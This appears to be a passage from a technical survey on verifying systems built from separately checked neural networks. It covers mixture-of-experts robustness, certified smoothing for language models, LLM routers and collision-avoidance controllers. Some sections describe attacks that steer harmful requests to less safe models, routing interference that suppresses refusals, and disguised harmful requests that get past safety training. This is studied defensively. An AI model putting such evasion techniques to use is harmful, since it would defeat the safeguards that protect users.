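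Hardening the experts as well improved the overall result but made the router easier to mislead. The router had adapted to the old experts, and its robustness did not carry over when they changed. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the router and the experts in turn, each against the latest version of the other. This raised accuracy under attack to 51.8%, from 45.6% when both were trained together. A full-size ordinary network reached 50.1% with more than three times as much computation per image. For piecewise assurance, this means that the results of a router's robustness test may no longer hold after someone improves the experts.

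Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* that the experts were more vulnerable to attack than the router. Their CIFAR-10 mixture had four experts and top-1 routing. Its accuracy was 54.7% on images designed to disrupt the router, 3.1% on images designed to disrupt the experts, and 52.5% under an attack on the whole mixture. The best possible attack on the whole mixture must do at least as much damage as the attack on the experts, because it could use the same images. The 52.5% figure therefore reflects a weak attack, and the mixture's accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 3.1%.

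Ordinary adversarial training was unstable because altering an image sometimes made the router choose an expert that had received little hardening. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for when an attack changes the output of the expert with the second-highest router weight. They also built a dual model, which adds the outputs of a standard mixture and a hardened one, weighted by 1 − α and α respectively. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.7 for the dual models.

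| Model | Unaltered images | Attack on whole model | Most damaging attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 92.1 | 52.5 | 3.1 |
| With adversarial training | 79.1 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| With the second-expert penalty as well | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Dual model, parts trained separately | 89.8 | 67.8 | 52.9 |
| Dual model, parts trained jointly | 92.3 | 74.6 | 68.7 |

AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, lowered the figures in the last column to 14.3% for the separately trained dual model and 45.6% for the jointly trained one. Joint training clearly helps, but these percentages depend heavily on the attack, so none of them is a guarantee.

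The paper also derives certified bounds. Suppose all outputs are probabilities, and the hardened mixture prefers the correct label to every rival by a margin of at least m. The standard mixture can pull the other way by at most 1 − α, so the label is secure as long as α times the hardened margin stays above 1 − α. If the hardened margin falls by at most D per unit of distance, the label cannot change within

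ε = (αm + α − 1) / (αD).

D is the sum of the router's rate of change and the weighted rates of change of the experts. For m = 0.8 and D = 10, the hardened mixture alone (α = 1) is secure up to a distance of 0.08. With α = 0.7, the distance shrinks to 0.037. With α = 0.5, no margin is large enough for a certificate, since m cannot exceed 1.

A second formula, for a single mixture, appears to overstate the safe distance. It includes how far the correct label's score can fall but not how far another label's score can rise. If the two scores are 0.6 − x and 0.4 + x, they tie at x = 0.1, but the formula gives a safe distance of 0.2. Both formulas also assume that the router's weights change gradually, so they don't cover the top-1 routers in the experiments.

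### What a routing mistake costs

When experts have failure rates instead of proofs, we can calculate the effect of routing errors. Suppose a company has separate models for medical, legal and other requests. Each specialist fails on 0.1% of requests in its own field and on 10% of all others. If 5% of medical requests go to the wrong specialist, the failure rate for medical requests is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%.

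The total failure rate is about six times the rate in the medical model's own test. Misrouted requests cause 84% of the failures, so making the medical model perfect would only lower the total to 0.5%. To keep the total below 0.2%, the router can misdirect at most about 1% of medical requests.

The calculation assumes that misrouted requests are no harder than the rest. But they may be unusual requests that the models also handle badly, and the true rate would then be higher.

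Many services now use a router that sends each whole request to one of several language models. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and compared them with an ideal router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. The best real routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points lower than the ideal, depending on the benchmark. This gap is the share of requests that the router sent to a model that failed when another would have succeeded.

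These figures show that good routing is hard, but they can't replace the 5% in the calculation, because the test questions are difficult and a failure is a wrong answer, not necessarily a harmful one. Some of the gap could come from lucky guesses, but when Lu and colleagues judged each model by the majority of ten attempts on one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained.

Routing errors are concentrated on questions that few models can answer, where the choice of model matters most. On a benchmark with nine models, 14% of the questions could each be answered by at most three models, and these questions accounted for 65% of the gap. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 20 small models. When at most three of them had the right answer, two of the leading routers were correct only 23% and 25% of the time. In a separate comparison of large models, the commercial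 router OpenRouter did no better than always using the best single model.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to routers learning mostly which models are good on average, and much less about which model will succeed on the request at hand. Increasing the training data to about 300,000 requests, with larger text encoders and more thorough training, improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. The researchers suspect that routers need to see part of a model's attempt before choosing.

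An average error rate is a poor guide to how the router handles requests designed to mislead it. If an attacker can reliably send medical requests to the wrong specialist, the failure rate in the example rises from 0.595% to 10%. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that such attacks move more harmful requests to the less safe model, and concludes that a system's security depends on its weakest model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) found that even without an attack, most of the routers it tested sent the majority of harmful requests to the weaker model. Those routers decided largely by the type of request, and sent coding and mathematics questions to the stronger model even when they were easy. A safety test of the stronger model therefore covers few of the harmful requests, so the weaker model has to pass the same test.

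## Can a guarantee be given for a mixture-of-experts language model?

Yes, a guarantee can be given, but so far only a narrow one. The model labels many copies of a short text, with part of each copy hidden, and the most common label wins. With high probability, changing a few words of the text will not change the winning label. This guarantee treats the whole model as one function. Nobody has a useful way to verify the experts of a language model separately and then combine the results.

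### An expert has no specification of its own

The experts in the last section were whole controllers or classifiers, so we could check their outputs. In a language model, an expert is only part of a layer. It turns one token's list of numbers into another list. The layer combines this list with the other experts' outputs and passes the result on, and the model produces words only after the last layer.

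The claim that "expert 17 in layer 9 is safe" has no agreed meaning, because the same output from that expert can contribute to a helpful or harmful answer, depending on the other experts and all the later layers.

Verifying every combination of experts is also out of the question. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, one of three models on which Wang and colleagues tested CertMoE, picks 4 of 60 experts in each of its 24 layers. That allows

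(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 487,635

selections per layer, and about 10¹³⁶ routes through the model for a single token. Each token takes its own route, so a sentence of 20 tokens has about 10²⁷³⁰ combinations. Phi-3.5-MoE, which picks 2 of 16 experts in 32 layers, still has about 10⁶⁶ routes per token.

Most of these routes probably never occur, and for very small changes we can ignore them and run the model on every variant. A 20-word sentence has about a million variants in which one word is replaced by another from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the model gives all of them the same label, no such replacement can change the label, however the inputs are routed. Replacing two words already gives about 475 billion variants.

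### A vote over partly hidden texts

Randomised smoothing, the voting method described in the first section, needs only a few hundred runs. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed the version used here. They designed it for images, where it hides random pixels. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted it to words and called their method RanMASK.

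Suppose a film review has 20 words. We hide 18 of them, let the model label the remaining two as positive or negative, and repeat this for every choice of two words. "Positive" gets 80% of the votes. Now an attacker changes three words. There are 190 ways to choose two words from 20, and 136 of them avoid all three changed words. In those 136 cases, or 71.6%, the masked copy is the same as before, so the model gives it the same label. Only the other 28.4% of the votes can change, so "positive" keeps at least 80 − 28.4 = 51.6% and still wins.

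If the attacker changes four words, 36.8% of the votes can change, and "positive" is guaranteed only 43.2%. The certificate for this review therefore covers up to three changed words.

In general, let n be the number of words, s the number left visible and d the number changed. The share of masks that leave at least one changed word visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If p is the winning label's share of the votes, the certificate requires

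p − Δ > 0.5.

For one changed word, Δ is s/n, the share of words left visible. Since p cannot exceed 1, this condition can hold only if the method hides more than half of the words.

In practice, the certifier runs a random sample of masks and calculates a lower bound on p. If all 500 copies in a sample get the same label, p is at least 99.4% with 95% confidence. A smaller sample gives a smaller bound, so the certifier issues fewer certificates, but they are just as reliable.

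The model has to classify each input from the small part it can see. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi left only 45 of the 784 pixels visible. The vote still labelled about 97% of the images correctly, and more than half of the images were certified against any change to eight pixels. Text is harder because a single word can decide the answer. Zeng and colleagues used SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, and AGNews, which has news items on four topics. With 90% of the words hidden, their model classified 91.1% of the AGNews items correctly but only 49.6% of the SST-2 sentences, which is no better than random guessing.

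### How CertMoE works

Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing is unreliable for mixture-of-experts models because changing a word can change which experts the model selects. In two of their models, small changes to the input altered the selection for more than half of the tokens. They therefore certify the expert selection first, then the label.

1. **Find the popular experts.** CertMoE hides 20% of the words at random and runs the model. In each layer it counts how many tokens chose each expert and notes the K experts with the highest counts, where K is the number that the router normally picks. It repeats this with many masks, which gives each expert a score: the share of masked copies in which it was among these K.
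2. **Form a pool.** In each layer, the Z experts with the highest scores form a pool, with Z larger than K. For Qwen on SST-2, the pool has 12 of the 60 experts.
3. **Certify the routing.** The method looks for the largest number of changed words for which the K leading experts must still come from the pool. The lowest score among the current leaders has to exceed the highest score outside the pool by more than 2βΔ, because a leader may lose up to βΔ while an outsider gains as much. The constant β is the chance that the router selects the expert in question when a changed word is visible.
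4. **Certify the label.** CertMoE blocks all experts outside the pools. The router then chooses from those that remain, and this restricted network goes through ordinary smoothing. The winning label must lead every other label by more than 2γΔ, where γ plays the same role for labels as β does for experts.
5. **Take the smallest result.** If the routing certificates cover three changed words in 23 layers and two in the last one, and the label certificate covers four, the final certificate covers two.

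Each of these certificates has a small chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related. Wang and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error for all the routing certificates together and 5% for the label, so the final certificate should have at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

They then attacked certified texts, changing no more words than each certificate allowed. A violation is a certified text whose label an attack changed. SelfDenoise, the second method in the comparison, has a language model fill in the hidden words before the text goes to the classifier. The table shows the results for 100 SST-2 sentences.

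| Model | Smoothing method | Certificates without CertMoE | Violated | Certificates with CertMoE | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 33% | 64 | 6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 96 | 39% | 42 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RanMASK | 89 | 39% | 44 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SelfDenoise | 86 | 39% | 22 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 36% | 38 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 90 | 36% | 31 | 0% |

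On AGNews, the violation rates were 8% to 30% without CertMoE and 0% to 17% with it. CertMoE roughly doubles the computation needed for a certificate.

### Routing does not invalidate smoothing

A mixture-of-experts model remains one function when its routing changes, because the router is part of the model and the same weights and text still produce the same label. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who explain the violations by saying that a change in routing turns the certified model into a different function. A ReLU network also uses different units for different inputs, and it is still regarded as one network.

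The proof for the film review doesn't depend on the model's internals, only on the fact that identical masked copies get identical labels, which is as true of a mixture of experts as of any other model. *SAFER* (2020), another smoothing method, swaps words for synonyms instead of hiding them and also needs only the model's outputs. For images smoothed with random noise, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives bounds that hold for every architecture.

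Unstable routing can still prevent a text from getting a certificate by making the model's labels erratic on masked texts, which leaves the winning label with fewer votes. But it can't make a correctly calculated certificate false. The objection is stronger against verifiers that analyze the weights and assume a fixed sequence of operations, because they must account for every expert the router could select within a cell.

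Violations were also likely without routing. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied RanMASK to Alpaca, a language model without experts. With at most 10% of the words changed, Alpaca's accuracy with RanMASK on SST-2 fell from 84% to 52.5% under one attack and to 48% under another. This is a loss of 38% to 43% of its correct answers, similar to the violation rates in the table. The comparison is rough because these figures include texts without certificates. Wang and colleagues did not test a model without experts themselves, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from routing.

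### What went wrong with the certificates

The sound condition p − Δ > 0.5 cannot produce any of the RanMASK certificates in the table. With 20% of the words hidden, a changed word remains visible in about 80% of the copies, so only about 20% of the votes are safe, and the condition requires more than half. Wang and colleagues also tried hiding 40% of the words, but that makes only about 40% of the votes safe.

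RanMASK uses a weaker condition, p − βΔ > 0.5, where p is the winning label's share of the votes among all copies and β is its share among the copies in which a changed word is visible. The formula is correct if β is correct, because the winning label can lose only votes it already had. Levine and Feizi in effect set β to 1, which is always safe. Zeng and colleagues replace β with p, citing an experiment in which the two were almost equal on average when the changed words were chosen at random.

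An attacker can choose which words to change. Suppose "positive" gets 80% of the votes and Δ is 0.35, but every copy that shows the word "wonderful" is labelled positive. If the attacker changes that word, β is 1, so only 80 − 35 = 45% of the votes are safe. The approximation uses 0.8 for β, which gives 80 − 28 = 52% and results in a certificate that may be false.

Even this approximation can't explain certificates at 20% masking. With β = p and Δ = 0.8, the left side of the condition is p − 0.8p = 0.2p, which is at most 0.2. Yet Zeng and colleagues report that with 20% of the words masked, the median SST-2 sentence had a certificate for one changed word.

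The likely cause is a counting error in the published pseudocode. It tests zero changed words, then one, then two, and stops at the first number that fails. It then returns that number instead of the previous one, so a text that passes for zero words and fails for one gets a certificate for one. With zero changed words, Δ is 0, so every text passes if the correct label has a clear majority.

The same error would explain other results in the paper. With 60% of the words hidden, the condition can't hold for two changed words, because only about 36% of the copies hide both. But the reported median for AGNews at that setting is two.

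If Wang and colleagues' version of RanMASK has the same error, nearly every correctly labelled text would get a certificate for one word. That would fit the 72 to 94 certificates RanMASK issued per 100 texts. Many of these certificates would then be false for any model, with or without experts.

CertMoE's own condition for the label is no easier to meet. With Δ = 0.8, the winner's lead must exceed 1.6γ. Wang and colleagues estimate β and γ from sampled votes, as RanMASK does. If γ is close to the winner's share of the votes, the lead would have to exceed that share, which is impossible. Estimating β is also a problem because its definition also involves the router's choices on the changed text, which the certifier can't sample without knowing what the attacker will write.

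*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between proof and program in AuditVotes, another smoothing method, which discards some of the noisy copies before counting votes. The proof requires the share of all copies that are both kept and given the winning label, but the program calculates the label's share among the kept copies only. If the method keeps 600 of 1,000 copies and 570 of those 600 get the label, the share is 57% by the proof's definition, but the program uses 95%.

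### A popular expert is not every token's expert

CertMoE needs the restricted network to give the same results as the full model. This is certain if every token, in every layer and every masked copy, uses only experts from the pool. But the routing certificate covers only the experts that are most popular across the whole sentence.

Suppose a layer picks two experts per token, and the pool contains A, B and C. In the full model, nine tokens of a ten-token sentence use A and B, while the word "not" uses D and E. The routing passes the test because A and B are the most popular experts in every masked copy. But the restricted network has to send "not" to two of A, B and C, so its output may differ from the full model's even on the unaltered sentence.

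One of the paper's examples suggests that the restricted network and the full model do disagree. Replacing "poem" with "anthology" in "it is like a poem" changed the label under RanMASK, which runs the full model. CertMoE certified the same sentence, and the attacks found no violation. Any CertMoE certificate covers at least one changed word, so this one should have ruled out a label change from that replacement. Unless chance in the sampling explains the difference, the replacement changed the full model's label but not the restricted network's. Wang and colleagues count violations against the vote each method uses, so CertMoE's low violation rates may describe the restricted network rather than the model people run.

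The size of the pool has an effect that the theory does not predict. These results are for Qwen on SST-2 with RanMASK.

| Experts in the pool | Certificates per 100 sentences | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as the router picks | 0 | – |
| 12 | 64 | 6% |
| 24 | 69 | 45% |
| 36 | 84 | 48% |
| 48 | 93 | 41% |

The strictest pool certified nothing, because the leading experts had to stay exactly the same in all 24 layers. Violations rise sharply as the pool grows, and Wang and colleagues say this is because larger pools constrain the routing less. But the rise is evidence against the label certificates, which are supposed to cover every selection within the pool. The limit of 10% should therefore hold for a pool of any size. With all 60 experts in the pool, the routing could never leave it, the restricted network would be the full model, and CertMoE would reduce to ordinary smoothing.

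The low rate with 12 experts depends on the pool size, which Wang and colleagues chose for each model and dataset using separate validation texts. That is a reasonable way to tune a filter for robust texts, and CertMoE does seem to work as one. If it had kept 64 of RanMASK's 94 certificates at random, we would expect about 21 violations, but there were four. Still, an error rate observed on test data is weaker than a proof.

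### How to read a violation rate

Finding no violations doesn't prove that the certificates are true. For DeepSeek with SelfDenoise, CertMoE issued 22 certificates on SST-2, and the attacks broke none. Even if the attacks found every weakness, this result would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 13% at 95% confidence. Real attacks try only a small part of the possible changes.

The 10% limit also applies to the texts tested, not to the certificates issued. Suppose none of 100 texts is robust and the method wrongly certifies each with a probability of 10%. It would issue about ten certificates, all of them false, and still be within the limit. Wang and colleagues test whether more than 10% of the issued certificates fail. For Qwen with SelfDenoise and CertMoE on AGNews, 14 of 81 failed, which they count as significantly more than 10%. Out of the 100 texts tested, 14 failures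 could easily be due to chance, but the 31 failures of RanMASK on Qwen and SST-2 and the 31 to 40 failures of CertMoE with the larger pools could not.

Some of the apparent violations may be sampling errors in the vote. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible masks, but the experiment used 100 random masks per prediction. If the true share for the correct label is 51%, a sample of 100 gives it fewer than 50 votes about 38% of the time. An attack that tries many variants has many chances to get such a sample. Levine and Feizi avoid this by letting the classifier abstain when the vote is too close.

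Hiding well over half of the words, setting β to 1 and counting enough votes gives a valid certificate for a mixture-of-experts model without CertMoE. This certificate will work better for news topics than for film reviews, and it covers only classification. Wang and colleagues suggest treating text generation as a series of classifications, one for each token. The errors would then add up, so keeping the total risk for a 100-token answer below 10% would allow a risk of only 0.1% at each step.

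### Where refusals come from

A label can serve as a specification for a classifier, but for a chatbot people mostly care whether it refuses harmful requests. If a single group of experts produced the refusals, a verifier could examine that group and then check that the router sends every harmful request to it. Researchers disagree about whether models work this way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing depends mainly on the topic. It changed a lot between topics, but little between refusing and complying with the same request, or between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. They conclude that refusals often arise inside the experts that would handle the topic anyway.

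Other researchers have found that interfering with the routing can suppress refusals, which suggests that refusals depend on a small number of experts or routers. Both findings can be true, because a refusal may need the usual routing even if the router does not decide whether to refuse.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show why the difference between safer routing and safer experts matters for piecewise assurance. They gave models ordinary safety training, which adjusts the router and all the experts together. The models then resisted more harmful requests, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers restored the original routing. The training had largely steered requests towards experts that were already safe and left the unsafe ones unchanged. Tests of the whole model would show progress, although a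 harmful request could still succeed if it reached an unsafe expert.

Their alternative, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn. It first finds experts that are unusually active when a disguised harmful request gets past the model's refusals, and trains only those experts to refuse while the router stays frozen. Then it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request like its plain version. In one test, leaving out the router step raised the rate of unnecessary refusals by 12 percentage points.

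Liang and colleagues tested RASA on three models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. It stopped nearly all the single-message attacks they tried, remained effective against an attack designed with knowledge of the method, and helped against attacks spread over several messages. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. Restoring the original routing did not undo the improvement, which is good evidence that the training had repaired the experts themselves.

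This doesn't guarantee that the experts are safe. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmless, and the tests covered a limited set of requests and attacks. There is also no specification that a verifier could prove the repaired experts meet. RASA makes the model's safety less dependent on one pattern of routing, but only tests of the whole model can show how safe it is.

### When other users' requests affect the answer

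So far we have assumed that the model's output depends only on the user's own text. In some mixture-of-experts systems, it can also depend on other requests, because the system processes many requests together in a batch and limits how many tokens each expert may handle. The limit keeps one heavily used expert from delaying the others.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, each token goes to one of ten experts, and each expert can process at most 125 tokens. If the router picks expert A for 140 tokens, the 15 over the limit go to their second-ranked expert or skip the experts in that layer, depending on the system. Other users' requests can affect which tokens are among the 15, so the same request can get different answers in different batches, even if the system has no deliberate randomness.

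The model is then a function f(x, b) of the request x and the rest of the batch b. A proof for every x with one particular b does not cover other values of b. The covering theorem still holds, but its cells must now cover every allowed combination of request and batch. In a batch of 32 requests, one user's certificate has to hold whatever the other 31 users send.

Smoothing has the same difficulty. Its proof assumes that identical masked copies get identical labels, but a capacity limit on the experts can make those labels differ. A certifier may also run hundreds of masked copies of one text in the same batch, where they compete for the same experts. In normal use, the text would share the batch with unrelated requests, so the votes might differ. If the other requests are random and independent of the user's text, one can include them in the sampling and certify the average vote over such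 batches. That certificate would not hold against an attacker who sends some of the other requests.

Systems without such limits avoid this problem, as do systems that process each request alone. Even without limits, batch size can affect rounding, as it did in the sabotaged digit classifier. When two router scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can also change which expert is selected. A certificate for the running model therefore needs either a fixed way of processing batches or a proof that covers both outcomes of every near-tie.

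## Does a system of separately verified networks stay safe as it runs?

A system of separately verified networks does not necessarily stay safe as it runs. A controller that runs over time works in a closed loop, where each output changes the world and therefore the next input. A proof about single decisions covers each decision in the sequence, but safety depends on the combined effect of all the decisions.

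Separately verified networks can meet their specification at every step and still allow a collision. Suppose another aircraft is flying straight towards ours, and we have proved that the controller always orders a turn in this situation. If the network that takes over after a left turn orders a right turn, and the one that takes over after a right turn orders a left turn, the controller can alternate between them every second. With strong turns of 3° per second, our heading then never strays more than 3° from the original course, and the aircraft collide.

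The covering theorem still holds here, since the controller orders a turn at every dangerous input. But proving this is weaker than proving that the aircraft never collide, which is a property of a whole flight.

### Stable parts, unstable whole

A switched system has several rules of motion and a switching rule that decides which one applies. Even if every rule is stable, meaning that it brings any starting point back to the origin, the switched system can be unstable. The standard example comes from a 1998 paper by Michael Branicky, and *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* builds a variant of it. A point (x, y) moves according to one of two matrices:

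A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1], so x changes at the rate −x + 10y and y at the rate −100x − y;

A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1], so x changes at the rate −x + 100y and y at the rate −10x − y.

To see that A₁ is stable, take V₁ = 10x² + y². Its rate of change is

20x(−x + 10y) + 2y(−100x − y) = −20x² − 2y² = −2V₁,

so V₁ shrinks steadily towards 0. For A₂, the same holds for V₂ = x² + 10y². Under either matrix alone, the point spirals clockwise into the origin. Each full turn takes about 0.2 units of time and reduces the distance from the origin by 18%.

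However, the distance from the origin does not fall throughout each turn, because the spirals follow stretched ellipses. Under A₁ the ellipse is √10, or about 3.16, times as tall as it is wide. The distance therefore roughly triples as the point moves from the x-axis to the y-axis, since the inward spiral reduces the factor of 3.16 by only about 5%. Over the next quarter-turn, the distance shrinks by more than it grew. Under A₂ the ellipse is wider than it is tall, so the distance grows as the point moves from the y-axis to the x-axis.

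The combined system uses A₁ in the second and fourth quadrants and A₂ in the other two. A point moving clockwise crosses the second and fourth quadrants from the x-axis to the y-axis, and the other two from the y-axis to the x-axis. It is therefore always on the part of an ellipse where its distance from the origin grows. That distance triples with every quarter-turn and grows about 82-fold with every full turn. Swapping the two matrices makes the distance shrink to less than 1% of its previous value with every full turn, even though the stability proofs for A₁ and A₂ are the same in both cases.

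If a single quantity shrank under both matrices, the system would be stable however it switched. No such quantity exists here, since one way of switching is unstable. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced multiple Lyapunov functions, which allow each rule its own shrinking quantity. A common form of the stability condition requires that whenever the system switches to a rule, that rule's quantity is no larger than at the previous switch to it. The example violates this condition. If the point starts at (1, 0) under A₁, V₁ is 10 at the start and about 820 when A₁ next takes over.

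Slow switching also helps. Under either matrix, the distance after time t is at most √10 × e⁻ᵗ times its starting value, so it falls overall if each matrix stays in use for at least 1.2 units of time, or about six turns.

Testing many switching patterns is a poor substitute for such a condition. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (Morris, 2025) constructs a four-dimensional system that switches between four rules and converges to the origin under every repeating pattern of switches, but is not stable under arbitrary switching.

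### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance prototype ACAS Xu is also a switched system. Its designers replaced a large lookup table with 45 networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network uses the five inputs described in the first section to score the five possible pieces of advice. Two more quantities determine which network runs: the previous advice, with five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each piece of advice therefore helps select the network that gives the next one.

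Since 2017, verification research has concentrated on the networks one at a time. Katz and colleagues, for example, produced "clear of conflict" proofs for 42 of them. Their ten properties became a standard benchmark. The best verifier now solves every problem in the benchmark, but none of the problems includes the aircraft's movement.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue that a much more important question is whether the networks prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They set up ten encounters at equal altitude, involving only five of the networks and the switching between them. In each encounter, the initial position of one's own aircraft could vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other.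 Two verification tools proved all ten encounters safe, one in about three minutes per encounter and the other in about 39 hours.

In two of the ten encounters, the two tools sometimes disagreed about the networks' advice. In simulations of one, a tail chase, the aircraft positions they computed differed by 243 feet on average. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the tools calculate motion are the cause. A loop can magnify such differences, because a tiny change in an input can alter the advice and then the rest of the flight.

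These proofs cover ten small sets of starting positions, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not claim full coverage. Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover the whole operating range in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favour the system. Its sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows its advice exactly and at once. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the second aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line. A real system would have to handle harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. Every flight starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range.

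Bak and Tran round the state before it reaches a network, with positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second, and headings in steps of 1.5°. This leaves finitely many inputs, so they can run the networks on them instead of analysing the weights. The search then works backwards.

1. Divide all possible collision states into cells.
2. For each cell, calculate every state from which the aircraft could have arrived there one second earlier.
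3. Keep only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat from those states. If none remain, no flight leads to that cell. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

The collision states span 4 cells for position, 11 for own speed, 12 for intruder speed and 240 for heading. Multiplying these together, then by five for the kinds of previous advice and two for whether the aircraft start at the same altitude, gives 1,267,200 starting cells for the search. Every flight that ends in a collision ends in one of these cells, so by the covering theorem, applied to the last moment of a flight, the rounded system is safe if the search clears all of them.

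The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these flights on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. They describe four such flights in detail.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft did not get clear |
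| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the system kept turning right until they met |
| 111 | 390 | The advice changed from a weak left to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

The second flight is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing how many near collisions occur with and without them over many simulated flights. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

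In the fourth flight, the advice changed just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision.

The third flight is weaker evidence than the others. The aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The flight also uses a network that Bak and Tran assign to 50 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, but that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues assign to 40 seconds. If 40 is right, the real system would use different networks during part of that flight. The other three flights are at equal altitude, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them.

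### Where the search did give a proof

In many of the collisions, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer rounding, to 250 feet for positions and 50 feet per second for speeds. The search cleared all 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. It failed again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the range that produced the flight at 964 feet per second.

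This proof is limited to speeds close to the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach. It also applies only to the system with rounding, and the original networks may give different advice on the unrounded values. Bak and Tran suggest that developers could build the rounding into the real system so that the proof applies to the function that runs, though the advice would be slightly worse.

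The search also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### What the simulations missed

The earlier certification work on ACAS Xu simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. To compare simulation with their own method, Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their ideal assumptions, drawing speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches for flights at equal altitude and 100 for flights with different initial altitudes.

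At equal altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 flights, so simulation alone would have shown that the system is unsafe. With different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million flights. At least 93 of those hundred batches contained no collisions.

The simulations alone could also have misled an engineer into thinking that an encounter was safe if the intruder was slow or one's own aircraft was fast. In the simulated equal-altitude collisions, the intruder always flew at 928 feet per second or more, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 390. One's own aircraft never exceeded 452 feet per second in the simulated collisions, but the search found a collision in which it flew at 882.

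### Networks that fail their own tests and avoid collisions

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) found the opposite case in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They studied a prototype of ACAS sXu, a related system for small aircraft, with 50 smaller networks trained to imitate a lookup table.

They first tested the networks one at a time. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advice into boxes and measured how much of each box the network gave that advice in. For 45 of the networks, they sampled about 1% of the boxes. The median network gave the expected advice in 99.66% of the tested volume, and the worst network did so in only 67%. Every network had counterexamples, so none was locally robust everywhere.

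Then they put the networks in a loop. They divided the possible relative positions and headings into cells and used a verifier to find all the advice a network could give within each cell. From this they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated the process. With 6.9 million cells the result was inconclusive, because the cells were so large that the calculation overestimated where the aircraft could go. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the aircraft are always at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same altitude.

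The networks can therefore give the wrong advice in some situations without causing a collision. Some of those situations may never come up in a flight, and in others the advice a second later may make up for the mistake.

This proof is also narrow, since it covers only one pair of speeds, 186 feet per second for one's own aircraft and 142 for the intruder. In all four of Bak and Tran's flights, the intruder was faster. The proof also assumes exact turns, and if turn rates can be off by 0.1° per second, the guaranteed distance falls to 819 feet. At 0.2° it falls to 475 feet, which is too little to rule out a near collision, though the true distance may be larger. The lookup table itself does worse in this analysis, with a guaranteed distance of 781 feet for exact turns.

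Proving the usual properties of single networks is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe flight. Property proofs for 42 of the ACAS Xu networks did not prevent collisions, while the ACAS sXu networks avoided collisions at the speeds studied even though they were not locally robust.

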